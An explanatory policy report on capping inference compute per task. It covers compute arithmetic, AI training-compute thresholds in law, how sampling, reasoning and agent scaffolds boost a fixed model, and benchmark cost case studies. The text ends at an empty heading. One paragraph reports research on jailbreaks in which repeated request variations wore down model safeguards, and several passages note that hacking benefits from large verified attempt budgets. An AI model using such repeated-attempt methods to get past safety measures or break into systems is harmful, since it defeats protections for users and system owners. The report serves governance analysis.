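# Caps on Inference Compute per Task as a Way to Limit AI Capability

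## What is inference compute, and why do training limits miss it?

A cap on inference compute per task would limit how much computation anyone may use to run a trained AI model on a single job. The proposal responds to a gap in existing law. Rules on advanced AI mostly determine which models they cover by the amount of computation used to train them. But a trained model can do more when its operator uses more computation to run it, by letting it reason for longer, having it attempt a problem many times, or leaving it to work for hours with software tools. None of this changes the model or the amount of computation used to train it.

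### Training a model and running it

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure that combines them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. During training, the developer feeds in trillions of fragments of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total computation this takes. Inference means running the trained model, which leaves the weights unchanged, and inference compute is the computation used to run it.

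Companies run inference for several purposes, and the chips do much the same arithmetic for all of them. The most familiar purpose is serving users, who may be people typing in a chat window or firms whose software sends requests. Developers also run their models internally to write code and help build the next model, and they test the models for dangerous abilities. Inference can also produce training data. A model writes text, the developer filters it, and the same model or another one is trained on what remains.

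The purpose of the inference still matters for policy. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training, and describes different problems for each. Rapid growth in inference at deployment could undermine rules that rely on training-compute thresholds. The effects of inference during training are harder to predict. The most extreme possibility is a form of recursive self-improvement, in which a model uses large amounts of inference compute to produce training data for a better model, which then does the same for the next.

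Training and inference also overlap. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Writing the attempts is inference in the engineer's sense, but it happens during a training run.

### FLOP, tokens and money

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The number of FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or data centre can do it. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the amount to the distance a car has travelled. By that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

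People often confuse total operations with operations per second, partly because "FLOPs" is used as an abbreviation for both. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, used both measures. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), one trigger applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and another to data centres with a theoretical maximum capacity above 10^20. Capacity here is a speed, so the second number means operations per second. A data centre with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would need a million seconds (about eleven and a half days) to perform 10^26 operations.

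Users and providers usually measure inference in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, or in money, because providers bill by the token. They rarely use FLOP. Money is the easiest of these units to see but the worst for comparing jobs, because prices include margins and discounts and change while the computation stays the same. A developer that runs its own model in-house may not produce a bill at all.

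As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. For each token, the chip multiplies each active parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Only active parameters count because many models send each token through only part of their weights, and the rest require no arithmetic. This is consistent with the better-known formula for training. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for AI providers, approximates training compute for some large models as 6 · P · D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Of the 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 come from the forward pass, which is the same computation as inference, and 4 come from the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights.

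So take a model with 10^11 (a hundred billion) active parameters, and have it write one billion tokens, enough text for several thousand novels:

2 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that job costs $10,000. Fifty thousand such jobs would together reach 10^25 FLOP, the lowest of the legal thresholds discussed below.

The Commission's guidelines also let developers estimate compute from hardware, as C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is their peak speed, and U is the share of that peak they achieve. One worked example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, at 50% utilisation. On those figures, the billion tokens take about 112 chip-hours. But chips that serve live requests can spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for the next request. At 5% utilisation,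 the job takes 1,120 chip-hours, and the operator pays for ten times as much hardware time to do the same arithmetic. An inspector who counts chips and hours but guesses the utilisation could misestimate the compute by a factor of ten.

The 2-FLOP rule leaves out idle chips. It also leaves out attention, the part of the computation in which a model relates each new token to the tokens before it. Attention takes more work as the text gets longer. It hardly matters in a short exchange, but over hundreds of thousands of tokens it can rival the rest of the computation, depending on the model's design. The Commission restricts its formula to cases where attention is negligible. Caching, by contrast, means that a count of every token entering the model overstates the work, because the provider can store the intermediate results from processing a document and reuse them when the document appears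 again.

These corrections are large enough to matter for a legal limit. The Commission expects developers' estimates of training compute to be accurate to within 30%, and in an ordinary agent run, caching alone can throw off an estimate of inference compute by more than that.

### What happens in an agent run

An agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The model itself only turns text into more text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that calls it repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and checks. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an agent's capability comes as much from the scaffold as from the model.

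Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in how a booking system handles dates. The scaffold sends the model the request and the relevant files, about 5,000 tokens. The model writes a plan: reproduce the fault, find the function responsible, repair it, run the tests. It then writes a tool call, a line in an agreed format that requests a run of the test suite. The scaffold detects the line, runs the tests and pastes the error messages into the transcript. Then it calls the model again with the whole transcript. The model writes a change to the code. The scaffold applies the change and reruns the tests, and two still fail. The scaffold adds those failures to the transcript, and the model tries a different repair. The loop continues until the tests pass or the scaffold reaches a limit that its programmer set.

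Say this takes ten calls, and the transcript grows steadily from 5,000 tokens to 20,000. The programmer's one request has then become ten calls to the provider, which contain about 125,000 tokens in total because each call includes everything that went before. With 10^11 active parameters, processing every transcript from scratch takes 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP. If the provider caches perfectly, the chips process each token only once, and the total drops to about 4 × 10^15 FLOP, roughly a sixth. Either figure could fairly be reported as the compute the bug took, depending on whether one counts the tokens sent or the work done.

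The model's weights never changed. The company that wrote the scaffold may not have trained that model or any other.

### What the thresholds count

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Providers of such models have to evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

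California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher. The act, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the earlier version and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has already opened a portal where developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by that date. Illinois has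 also enacted a frontier-AI law, which adds independent audits.

All of these laws derive to some degree from the 2023 executive order, which Pistillo and colleagues call the first living example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Like the order, the European, Californian and New York laws set thresholds, not caps. A developer may train a model of any size, but above the threshold it takes on duties to report, assess and publish.

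Running a model for longer doesn't bring it closer to any of these thresholds. For example, a model with 10^11 parameters trained on 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the Commission's formula, which is under the European threshold and far under the American ones. If customers have the model write 10^14 tokens over the following year, that takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP of inference, twice the European threshold and more than three times the training compute. For legal purposes, the model's training compute is still 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and it would be even if one customer had used all of that inference on one problem.

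The law also doesn't cover the firm that builds the scaffold, because writing a scaffold uses no training compute. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties in Europe only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The one real exception is inference that produces training data. When a developer trains a model on synthetic text that it keeps private, the European Commission counts the computation used to generate that text, including any text the developer discarded. Suppose the developer of the model above has it write 3 × 10^13 tokens in private, keeps the best tenth, and trains the model further on those. Generating all the text adds 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the extra training adds 1.8 × 10^24, which brings the model's total to 1.38 × 10^25 and puts it over the European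 line. If the model had written the same tokens for customers instead, generating them would not have counted. Test runs and the generation of publicly available synthetic data don't count either.

Ansari lists the AI Act as "silent" on inference. That's right about serving users and a little too strong as a general statement.

A model can also fall under Article 51 if evaluations show high impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it, so regulators could in principle reach a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous in long runs. Caputo doubts that this will matter much in practice, because an office with few staff needs some way to decide which models to look at, and the compute figure is the only cutoff in the article. He also thinks one would have to stretch the phrase about computation "used for its training" quite far to cover the new reasoning models, which owe part of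 their ability to the computation they do after a user asks a question. Even if the Commission designates a model, its operator can still run it for as long as they like.

The American laws partly cover inference inside the developer's own company. California and New York both require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send the state summaries of those assessments, by default every three months. But these requirements apply only to developers that have trained, or set out to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. How heavily a company uses a model internally does not affect whether the law applies.

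Legislators had decent reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate it before a run begins, that others can verify it afterwards, and that frontier runs cost so much that a threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms. Inference compute has hardly any of these advantages. When a model is released, nobody knows how much compute its customers will use on their hardest problems, and the total is never final. Pistillo and colleagues treat a training threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, not as a full measure of risk. Thresholds remain useful for that purpose, but they become less reliable as developers learn to substitute inference compute for training compute, at an exchange rate that varies from task to task.

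### What a useful cap would have to do

Lawmakers could respond without a cap, for instance by requiring developers to test their models at high inference budgets. A cap is less targeted, and it has to meet four conditions to be worth having.

For a per-task cap to limit dangerous capability, the runs it stops must be ones that would have achieved something dangerous that a run using less compute could not have achieved just as well. The compute must also be measurable by someone whose figures a regulator has reason to trust. The gap between 4 × 10^15 and 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP for a single bug fix suggests that even an honest provider would need a precise definition of compute. Finally, it must be possible to assign the compute to a task. A data centre's monthly total doesn't show which calls belong to the same task, such as the ten about the booking system.

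Finally, the cap must allow ordinary use. One customer might use a billion tokens to translate a hospital's archive, while another uses a billion looking for ways to break into the hospital's network. For a model with 10^11 active parameters, each job would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

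## How does extra inference compute make a fixed model more capable?

Apart from attention, a language model does the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, whether the token is part of a greeting or a proof. If a problem needs more arithmetic than the model does for one token, the model has to spread the work over many tokens, or its operator has to run the model many times.

### Longer reasoning

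A model that must answer 47 × 86 immediately has to start writing the answer after a single pass through its weights. If it can write out steps first, it can calculate 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 4,042. Each intermediate result stays in the text, where later passes can use it. Mistakes stay there too, so the model can detect contradictions between lines and go back to correct them. Engineers call the tokens a model writes before its answer "reasoning tokens".

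Models differ in how much they gain from extra inference compute. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in late 2024, to reason at length. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that a non-reasoning model of similar size would need ten times the training compute to match reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Part of the gain from longer reasoning therefore depends on earlier training, so an older model that writes for just as long may gain much less.

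Ruiloba Portilla also compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. Users can set either to low, medium or high reasoning effort. Both usually scored higher with more reasoning, and the larger one scored higher at every token budget, but the benefit of extra tokens varied a lot. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that deal with customers, the smaller model gained more. These comparisons are rough because each model's gain on each benchmark was estimated from only two points, the low and high settings.

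More reasoning eventually stops helping. For four benchmarks, Ruiloba Portilla grouped published runs by token count and averaged the ten best scores in each group. The averages rose with token count and then flattened. In most half-year periods, the run that used the most tokens did not get the highest score. The groups mix many models, so they can't show that any one model got worse by reasoning for longer. But they give no sign of a model that keeps improving the longer it reasons. Newer models do generally reach their best scores at larger token budgets than older ones did.

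### Many attempts at the same problem

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs on the same problem produce two different attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p = 1%, the chance of at least one success after 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After about 460 attempts it is 99%. The operator can therefore raise the success rate from 1% to 99% by using about 460 times the compute of one attempt, without changing the model's weights.

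The same formula gives the effect of a cap. If a cap allows only half of those 460 attempts, the chance of success falls from 99% to 90%. A cap of 46 attempts, a tenth of the budget, still leaves a 37% chance. If the model were better at the task, with p = 10%, 46 attempts would give it a 99% chance, so the cap would have almost no effect.

It is reasonable to treat repeated attempts by one model at one problem as independent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compared five separate sessions in which the same small model tried each of 500 maths problems 256 times. Each problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions. The chance that a single attempt succeeds, p, may be zero for some problems, and no number of attempts helps with those.

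Benchmarks report averages over many problems, and the averages rise much more slowly than the formula suggests. Take three problems that a model solves in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of attempts:

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | Average of the three | Formula with the average p (3.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% | 31% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% | 98% |
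| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% | 100% |

The model has almost certainly solved the easiest problem after a few dozen attempts, so any further improvement has to come from the harder ones. Bay and Yearick prove that putting an average success rate into the formula always gives an upper bound. The actual result can be far below that bound. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repair real software faults from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every fault had had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them.

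In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed that the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, and confirmed this on 128 maths problems. Across a benchmark, the share of unsolved problems can fall more slowly, as a power law of roughly k^−b, if the benchmark contains enough very hard problems. More exactly, this happens when the density of problems with single-attempt success rate p behaves like p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law. If b is 0.3, for example, each halving of the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts.

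Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the theory on jailbreaks. Attackers had sent variations of 159 harmful requests to several models until the safeguards failed, and each request again followed the exponential curve. With one small model, Llama 3 8B, the attackers succeeded on every request within their budget, so no hard requests were left to slow the average improvement. Someone with a single target faces the steep curve for that one problem, regardless of the benchmark average.

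### Finding the correct attempt

All of these figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but using the result still requires finding the correct attempt among hundreds of wrong ones. A verifier can do this, such as a test suite for a computer program or a proof checker for a formal proof. When there is no verifier, the usual substitute is a majority vote, in which the system returns the most common answer.

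Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 30% of attempts, one particular wrong answer in 40%, and various other answers in the rest. Taking a vote over a thousand attempts, with the most common answer winning, would almost always produce that wrong answer, while someone with a reliable verifier would have a 97% chance of success after ten attempts. If the model were still right 30% of the time but no wrong answer came up in more than 10% of attempts, the vote would nearly always be right. In both cases, once there are enough attempts to show which answer is the most common, further attempts don't change the result of the vote.

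Bay and Yearick used published logs to compare how often a model produces a correct answer with how often voting selects it. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of school maths problems, it produced the correct answer at least once for practically every problem, but voting levelled off at 87%. On harder problems, the even smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced a correct answer for 88% within 256 attempts, while voting reached only 45% and gained little after the first 64. These models are old and small, and current ones would score higher on both measures, but the mechanism doesn't depend on size. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models on hard science questions, a vote over 64 attempts did worse than a single attempt on most of the problems. It also tested two warning signs that take little compute to check, the agreement among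 the first few attempts and the model's uncertainty about each token, and neither predicted which problems voting would make worse.

Most verifiers make mistakes. A test suite, for example, covers only some inputs, so a wrong program may pass it. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 1% of attempts, and the tests accept every correct program but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 correct programs and 99 wrong ones pass. A program picked from those that passed is correct about half the time, and another million attempts won't improve the odds. The flaw has little effect at first: after ten attempts, the chance of ending up with a correct program is 9.2%, against 9.6% with perfect tests. After a hundred it is 44% against 63%, and it then levels off at about 50%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that, in general, results with small budgets are almost the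 same as with a perfect verifier, while results with large budgets reach a limit. Asking an AI verifier several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't always raise that limit, because its errors on the same candidate tend to repeat.

In geometry problems with numerical answers, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) also finds that models can produce correct answers that the system fails to select. When correct answers were rare among the attempts, the verifier often ranked a wrong one first. Only a small fraction of the correct answers that the system selected had a sound derivation. Ensembles of verifiers, mixtures of models and several other remedies did not consistently close the gap between producing and selecting correct answers. The most reliable improvements came from training the verifier on the same kind of problem and using a stronger model to write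 the attempts.

The returns to a very large number of attempts depend on how easily and accurately someone can check the results. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, expected few economically relevant tasks to allow this kind of checking, but they named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. In hacking, an attempt to break into a test copy of a system either works or doesn't, so a large compute budget can make success more likely, and a cap would reduce that gain.

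### Checking the work along the way

A verifier that can check unfinished work saves far more compute than one that can check only the final result. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. A complete attempt is correct once in 1,024 tries, so the model writes about 10,000 steps on average per correct proof. If a verifier checks each step as the model writes it, the model needs two tries per step on average, or 20 steps in all.

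Real search methods work between these extremes. In Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaZero used to play board games, a neural network proposes promising moves. The search follows each one some way, estimates who is winning, and spends more effort on the branches that look best. Villalobos and Atkinson examined AlphaZero-style programs for the board game Hex. At lower levels of play, about forty times more search made up for using a tenth of the training. Near perfect play, further improvement required deeper search, not just more training.

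Written reasoning lacks the exact rules and definite winner of a board game, so a search over it must estimate which unfinished arguments are worth continuing, and that estimate can be wrong. Still, Tree-of-Thoughts, an early method of this kind, improved steadily each time users multiplied the number of branches.

### Agents that repair their own errors

An agent run is a long chain of steps, and a single bad step can make it fail. If a task has 100 steps and the agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right, its chance of completing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

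If the scaffold checks every step and allows one retry when it detects a failure, a step fails for good only if both tries fail, which happens once in 10,000 times. The chance of completing the task becomes 0.9999^100, or about 99%. Only one step in a hundred needs a retry, so the agent takes 101 steps on average instead of 100. If a check takes a tenth of the compute of a step, the whole run uses about 11% more compute than before, and if a check takes as much as a step, the run uses about twice as much. In the booking-system example, the check was a test suite, which runs on an ordinary processor and uses no inference compute except what the model needs to read the results.

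With repeated sampling, an operator who can check only the finished work has to rerun the whole task, and needs up to ten complete runs, or 1,000 steps, to reach the same 99% success rate. The difference grows with the length of the task. On a 1,000-step task, an agent without checks succeeds about once in 23,000 runs. With a check and one retry per step, it succeeds 90% of the time, in about 1,010 steps.

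This arithmetic assumes that the scaffold catches every failure. If it catches 90% of them, the 100-step agent completes its task about 90% of the time, and if it catches half, about 60%. The arithmetic also assumes that the second try is as likely to work as the first. If the agent failed because the step is too hard for it, the retry will probably fail too. If retries work only half the time, overall success is about 61% even with perfect detection. Some failures can't be retried, as when the agent has deleted the only copy of a file. Villalobos and Atkinson left self-repair and splitting tasks into parts out of their estimates, partly because they found little data on how the gains grow with compute.

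Even with these discounts, a good scaffold can greatly raise capability with little compute. A per-task cap low enough to forbid ten complete runs would still allow the 101-step run. The cap would hold back an operator with a lot of compute and a poor scaffold but barely affect one who has worked out how to check each step.

### How much training can inference replace?

More training raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and more inference raises k, the number of attempts. When p is small, the sampling formula depends almost entirely on p × k, so for a single task we can calculate how many extra attempts make up for less training. Suppose one model solves a task once in a thousand attempts, and a model with ten times the training compute solves it once in fifty. The smaller model needs about twenty times as many attempts to do equally well. This ratio would be different on a task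 where the larger model was only twice as likely to succeed per attempt, or ten thousand times as likely.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a simplified mathematical model. Extra compute helps more at inference than in training when the system can score its attempts well and the task is fairly easy. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

Later authors have mostly relied on estimates that Villalobos and Atkinson made in 2023, before reasoning models existed. For most language tasks, they expected 10 to 100 times more inference compute per query to make up for about 10 times less training compute. For tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts, 100 to 1,000 times more inference could make up for about 100 times less training. Where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do little harm, they thought 100,000 to a million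 times more inference could make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training.

In Villalobos and Atkinson's data on AlphaCode, a program-writing system from 2022, the scope for replacing training compute with inference depended heavily on the verifier. If the system could test every program it wrote, the trade held over several factors of ten. If it could submit only ten of them, inference could replace at most a factor of 10 in training, and doing so took about 28 times more inference. They had low confidence in the largest figures because they had extended the fitted curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier maths benchmark, extra inference eventually stopped helping, even with unlimited checking.

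Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, give nearly the same numbers. They say that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute "usually" reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, without limiting this to tasks that break into steps, and they keep the larger range for maths and coding. The two papers share an author and this one cites the other for its rates, so it is hardly independent confirmation. It does add some measured examples. On a maths benchmark, ten times the samples helped as much as five times the training compute, and on a coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute.

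In the best-known example, from Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord imagines a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that gets 10,000 times more inference and performs like a model trained with 10^27. Its training compute would be below the European threshold, but it would perform like a model above the American ones. His rule of thumb counts each order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 orders of magnitude of training, which gives 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or roughly 10^27. By Villalobos and Atkinson's rates, a gain of that size is plausible for programming or formal proof. For most language tasks, they would expect extra inference to stop substituting for training long before the gain reached a factor of 1,000 in training compute.

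Ord acknowledged that a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute, but wrote that developers were quickly finding ways around such plateaus. His evidence was that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on one benchmark. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show what the extra inference did by itself. In the revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, he writes that ten times more inference can be worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training, and that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives a similar limit on how far extra inference can substitute for pre-training.

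The most recent check, by Ruiloba Portilla in August 2026, compared how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole benchmark, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, which is just under 1.2 orders. The corrected figure is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range for ordinary language tasks.

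Smaller models also use fewer FLOP per token, so the difference in compute is smaller than the difference in tokens. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, as Pistillo and Villalobos assume for efficiently trained models, the smaller models would use about a third as many FLOP per token, and fourteen times the tokens would take less than five times the compute. The two gpt-oss models are much closer in size, with 3.6 and 5.1 billion active parameters, and at that ratio fourteen times the tokens would take about ten times the compute. Developers don't publish the training compute of most closed models, so the division into 10^24 and 10^25 is also an estimate.

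| Source | Tasks | Extra inference | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Most language tasks | 10–100× | about 10× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Sequential or divisible tasks | 100–1,000× | about 100× |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Cheaply checked tasks | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000× |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | General | 100–1,000× | about 100× |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Maths and coding | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000× |
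| Forethought | Illustrative example | 10,000× | about 1,000× |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Science questions | 14× (tokens) | about 10× |

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the data somewhat weaken Ord's worry. The two nearly agree on the rate but disagree about how far inference can substitute for training. Ord's 0.7 means 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, which is the figure Ruiloba Portilla reports. The 2026 comparison covers only a factor of ten in training compute and leaves out repeated sampling with a verifier, where the largest gains should be. The claim that a million times more inference can replace up to 10,000 times more training therefore still rests on AlphaCode's results from 2022 and a long extrapolation. This claim matters most for a cap if it turns out to apply to hacking.

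## How much capability have expensive runs bought?

In the few published comparisons of one model at two widely separated compute budgets, each tenfold increase raised scores by roughly 4 to 19 percentage points. Most of the famous high-compute results are harder to interpret because the developers also changed the scaffold or combined several models. Extra compute therefore explains only part of those gains.

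To compare cases with different budgets, one can divide the gain in percentage points by the number of tenfold steps between the budgets:

points per tenfold = (higher score − lower score) / log10(higher budget / lower budget).

If spending 100 times as much raises a score from 40% to 60%, the average gain is 10 points per tenfold increase in spending. This rate applies only to the range of spending tested. It usually falls as a model runs out of easy problems, and no score can exceed 100%.

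### OpenAI's o3 preview

ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that connects the grids in each pair and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested an early version of o3 in December 2024. At OpenAI's direction, it ran the model with 6 samples per puzzle and with 1,024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that, on 100 unpublished puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples and 87.5% with 1,024.

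The larger setting used about 172 times as much compute, and average token use per puzzle rose from 335,000 to 57 million. Since log10(172) is 2.24, the 11.8-point gain works out to 5.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. The extra compute roughly halved the share of puzzles that o3 got wrong. On a separate set of 400 public puzzles, the score rose from 82.8% to 91.5% with 86 times as many tokens, which is a gain of 4.5 points per tenfold increase. Time per unpublished puzzle rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, so many of the samples must have run in parallel.

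As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, only the number of samples changed between the two settings, so this comparison is close to a controlled experiment. But ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system used its samples. OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which probably raised its scores at both settings.

Most of the jump that made the result famous came before the 172-fold increase. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier in 2024, and o3 reached 75.7% with 6 samples. Inference compute also accounts for some of that difference, because even the low-compute setting used hundreds of thousands of tokens per puzzle. ARC Prize argued that spending more on GPT-4 could not have produced these scores.

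The dollar figures for these runs have changed twice since publication. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison (2024) recorded the original cost of the 6-sample run on the public puzzles as $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens. OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, so any price was a stand-in. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, which raised the listed cost of the same run tenfold, to $66,772. In December 2025 it switched again, to o3-pro's $80 per million tokens, which puts the unpublished puzzles at $26 each with 6 samples and $4,560 each with 1,024. At the March price, the larger figure would have been about $34,000.

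One row of the cost table seems not to reflect the last correction. It lists the 6-sample run on the public puzzles at $66,772, but the run's 111 million tokens would cost $8,880 at $80 per million. None of these changes affects the ratio of 172 or the rate per tenfold increase, which is a good reason to trust the ratios more than the dollar amounts.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 belongs on a separate curve. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI had confirmed that this was a different model from the preview, tuned for products and not trained directly on the puzzles, with less inference compute available. Any of these differences could explain part of the lower scores.

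### Open problems at $300 each

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark, which ends each attempt after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures from the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems, picked conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult, and all were open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

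A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. One cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. A better model therefore resolved more at a fixed budget, but nobody reported giving the older models a larger budget, so it is unknown whether they could have caught up.

Epoch AI did give Astra more compute. Across all its attempts, the model used more than $220,000 of compute and resolved five of the 68 problems. Spending was about eleven times the roughly $20,000 that Adamczewski and Bloom give for the benchmark run. The share of problems resolved was 4.4 percentage points higher, a gain of about 4 points per tenfold increase in spending. This comparison is weaker than the one for o3. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that the extra attempts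 don't count as a benchmark score, because the budgets, the agent's set-up and the number of attempts per problem all varied.

The $20,000 figure is also doubtful. It matches 68 budgets of $300, but attempts could exceed that limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 before the software stopped them, which puts the whole run at about $37,000. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it was over the limit. Going from three conjectures at $37,000 to five at $220,000 still gives about 4 points per tenfold increase in cost.

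The costs of individual solutions are more useful for judging a cap. Astra succeeded in 14 attempts. Ten of them cost less than $300, and all ten were on the same two conjectures. The other three conjectures were solved only in attempts that cost between $363 and $1,384. With a firm limit of $100 per attempt, Astra would have solved only one of the five conjectures. With a limit of $300 it would have solved two, and with $650 all five. These estimates hold only if the model would have worked the same way under a different limit. It might not have, because it could see how much of its budget remained and paced itself accordingly.

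The limit made no difference in either direction for most of the set. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, two to five at each, and resolved none. That is too few attempts per conjecture to distinguish one that a model solves once in a hundred tries from one it can never solve.

The $300 also has to pay for both finding an argument and translating it into Lean, and the translation can be a far bigger job. Epoch AI gives the example of an Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had already solved in an 18-page proof. Formalising that proof took 1.2 million lines of code. A mathematician willing to check a written proof by hand might get the same argument from the model for much less.

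By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI lists no budget for them, so there is no way to tell how much of OpenAI's progress came from compute and how much from a better model or agent.

### One model, two harnesses

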